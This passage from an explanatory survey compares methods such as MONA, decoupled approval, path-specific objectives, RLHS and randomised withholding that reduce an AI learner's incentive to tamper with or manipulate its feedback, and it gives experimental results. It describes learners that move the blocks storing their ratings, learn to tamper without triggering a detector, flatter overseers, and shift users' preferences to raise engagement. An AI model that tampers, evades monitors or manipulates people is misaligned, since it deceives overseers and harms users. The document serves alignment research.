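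MONA also leaves the learner with an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is, although Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. They say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, where a single flattering answer earns the reward. It would therefore do little about most of the chatbot behaviour that Williams and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found, and the approval it collects is no better evidence of what people want.

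MONA also limits the learner's ability, because it can't teach good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

### Rating an action the learner did not take

Sometimes an action immediately distorts the feedback about itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the learner takes from the action the human rates. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out the first, and asks for a rating of the second. Training uses the rating only to adjust how likely the second action is.

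Suppose a learner chooses between working, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. Under ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupled approval, if the learner tampers half the time, the extra 10 is equally likely to be added to a rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favours working.

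This method also helps with the second aim. The average ratings are too high, but the difference between them is exactly right, so a learner could use that difference to infer which action the person prefers and by how much.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where learners collected apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the learner could push or throw.

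| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the learner can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the remaining 6% is accidental, since those learners had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. The detector penalised any tampering it detected, but the learner eventually learned to tamper without triggering it. Short-horizon approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could rate actions whose results they never saw.

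The guarantee assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, but influencing what people want usually raises some ratings more than others. Showing Bob conspiracy theories makes him approve of being shown them, but doesn't similarly raise his opinion of being left alone. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising.

Decoupling can still help with Bob, up to a point. Suppose he gives his rating after the system has acted, and always rates being left alone at 0. If the system asks about the action it has just taken, the influenced Bob always rates the influence, at +100. If it chooses the question independently and influences him with probability p, the average rating of influence is

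100p − 100(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is more than one half. A system that starts out influencing Bob rarely will therefore learn to stop, while one that starts out doing it most of the time will learn to do it always. This fits a conjecture by Uesato and colleagues that the method can tolerate self-aggrandising actions if they are rare enough.

### Ignoring one path of influence

If a designer knows which part of the world the learner shouldn't exploit, the score can leave out any gain that comes through it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part delicate. A person's political views are an example, because a reward for them is hard to write and manipulating them can easily do harm. The method scores each action by what it would have achieved if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default.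 Counterfactual reward learning is the special case in which the delicate part is the reward function.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent calculates its score as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1.

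The agent has no incentive to push the person into the river, but if it does so by accident, it will take advantage of the change and use the short path. This is because it plans from the new situation.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Marking the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift and barely reduced the accuracy of the recommendations. But the preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommender chose articles at random. The method therefore also assumes what the paper calls stability, meaning that side effects the learner has no reason to cause are unlikely to be harmful. Stability seems hard to prove, though an example can disprove it.

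Removing the incentive leaves the evidence distorted, as with the shopping site's coin toss, because users' later clicks would also reflect what the recommender had shown them. Calculating the score also requires some of the missing information, since the designer has to predict how people's preferences would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so the designer has to add assumptions about how people change or use a rough substitute, such as freezing preferences at their current values.

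### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

A developer can learn such predictions from records of past recommendations and choices. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model that estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The records don't contain the preferences themselves, so the model passes its estimate through an assumed choice model, similar to the Boltzmann formula, and training adjusts the estimate until it predicts what the user chose next. The developer can then simulate how users would change under a new recommender before deploying it.

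The developer needs a baseline to decide which changes to penalise, and the paper uses two. The first is the user's initial preferences, which makes every change suspect, including those that come from learning. The second is meant to capture how preferences would change naturally, ideally if the user could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can observe this, so the paper approximates it with the preferences a user would develop with a random recommender.

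The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Each column in this table shows how the users' choices score under a different set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
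| Maximises all three columns over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement moved users to preferences that were easier to satisfy, and what they ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. The third recommender did much better in the last two columns, as expected, because its training rewarded those measures. The accompanying 30% fall in engagement is more informative.

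These figures come from training and scoring with the simulated users themselves. In practice, a developer would have only the learned model, which overestimated the harmful recommender's scores. When the researchers both trained and scored that recommender with the learned model, its three scores totalled 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but a developer who used it to decide whether a single recommender was safe enough could be badly misled.

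Neither baseline is neutral. In this simulation, random recommendations also moved users away from their initial preferences, in the opposite direction from the recommenders that maximised engagement. On a real site, a random selection would reflect whatever the catalogue contained. Carroll and colleagues treat the changes described by the baselines as probably safe, not as ideal, and accept that the penalty will also discourage some good changes.

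The method addresses both aims, but it relies on the assumed choice model to infer preferences from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model predicted users' choices less accurately, so a developer could use prediction errors to improve the model. Prediction errors would not reveal the ambiguity in the savings account example, where both explanations predict the same choices.

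### Waiting for the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice affects their guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the person has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences can be slow or harmful, so they simulate the consequences instead. In their main example, a chatbot that knows the features of several products advises a shopper, who decides whether to buy one. A second model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the shopper needed. This simulation can leave out the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the result by exaggerating.

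Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight. A language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings. They tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. True utility in this table is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

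| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are poor evidence. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result, although one had left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The hindsight ratings were more informative, and training on them removed much of the incentive to mislead.

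This is good evidence for advice whose results are easy to check. But the experimenters told participants what to want, so the chatbot couldn't change their preferences. If a chatbot persuaded a shopper that she didn't need 8K, she might be satisfied in hindsight. Influenced Bob would also give a high rating after seeing the consequences. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their second ratings couldn't reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good product.

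MONA and RLHS give opposite advice about whether feedback should depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that outcome-based feedback restores the incentive to cheat over several steps, as it did in the loan experiment. They would keep outcomes out of the feedback and use other methods against sycophancy. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in what the learner could affect. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution by describing it, whereas the loan model's summary determined the decision that the experimenters scored. Hindsight feedback seems the better choice when the learner can mislead people about a result but can't affect how it is measured. The objection to it is much stronger for an agent that acts over many steps and could tamper with the measurement.

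### Withholding influence at random

The most direct way to measure influence is to remove it for a random group of people and compare them with everyone else. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. In their model, each title has a value for each viewer, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it, much as promotion adds k to the shopper's taste t. They fitted the model to the choices of two million users, assuming that Netflix's recommendations were effectively random once the model accounted for the information available to the recommender.

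The model was checked against an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more or less prominent. The model's estimates of which titles viewers switch to when another becomes less attractive or available had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's estimates.

In the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. But Netflix targets its recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues compared viewing by people who received a recommendation with viewing by an average user who didn't. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the difference, 6.8% came from the effect that a recommendation has on anyone, and 41.9% came from the extra effect on the people Netflix had targeted. A learner that attributed the whole difference to taste would be wrong about nearly half of it.

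The assumption that recommendations are as good as random fails if the model leaves out something the recommender used. The shopping site would have this problem if it had promoted A based on customers' age and its new model left out age. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that this happens often because standard engineering practices leave available data unused. Even A/B testing, where a company compares versions of its system on different users, can introduce the problem.

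Proper randomisation avoids that problem, but not the problem of effects that persist. Suppose a year of promotion has permanently raised the customer's own taste for A from −1 to 0, and the site now starts withholding promotion at random. Her log-odds of choosing A are 0 without promotion and 2 with it. The experiment correctly shows that promotion now adds 2 and that she is now indifferent between the products without it, but it doesn't show that she used to prefer B.

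The Netflix model also has this limitation. It represents each user's taste as a function of what that user has watched, so if last month's recommendations changed what someone watched, the model includes that change in this month's taste. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating the causes of persistence. That suits their purpose of measuring the value of recommendations to Netflix, and they avoid precise claims about the value to users.

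Influence can also spread between people. Suppose customers talk about what the site promotes to them, and this talk adds 2 to everyone's log-odds if the site promotes A to all of them and 1 if it promotes A to half.

| Who sees the promotion | Log-odds with promotion | Log-odds without promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | −1 |
| A random half | 2 | 0 |
| Everybody | 3 | – |

An experiment that promotes A to half the customers measures an effect of 2, but promoting A to everybody rather than nobody has an effect of 4. The unpromoted customers also look indifferent in the experiment, although they would prefer B if A were not promoted to anyone.

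A site can reduce the effect of earlier promotion by withholding promotion from some customers from the day they join. It can also reduce the influence that customers who see promotion have on those who don't, by randomising over whole communities that have little contact with each other. Both methods are expensive, and neither is possible once everyone has been using the system for years. A developer who may want to know what people preferred before the system influenced them therefore has to start collecting this data at launch.

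Randomisation can also measure how the form of a question affects the answers, but it can't show which answers to believe unless the experimenters already know the reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did.

The routes in this table are the four from the rug example: options, information, wants and way of choosing or answering.

| Method | Route of influence addressed | Information needed | Remaining failure |
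|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | Any, if the influence pays off slowly | How soon influence pays off and how soon its costs appear | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval | Any, if the influence takes several steps | An overseer who can judge each step without seeing its outcome | A single answer that misleads or flatters the overseer |
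| Decoupled approval | Way of answering, if all ratings shift equally | Ratings of actions that the learner did not take | Influence that makes people approve of that same influence |
| Path-specific objectives | Whichever the designer marks as delicate, usually wants | A default, and a model of how people would change under it | Harmful side effects that the learner has no incentive to cause |
| Penalties for predicted preference shifts | Wants | Varied past records, a choice model and a baseline | A wrong choice model, or a baseline that penalises good changes |
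| Feedback in hindsight | Information | Real or simulated consequences that the learner can't distort | Changed wants, and consequences that nobody sees or simulates |
| Random or withheld exposure | Any that the learner can switch off | A full record of who saw what | Effects that persist or spread, and an incentive that remains |
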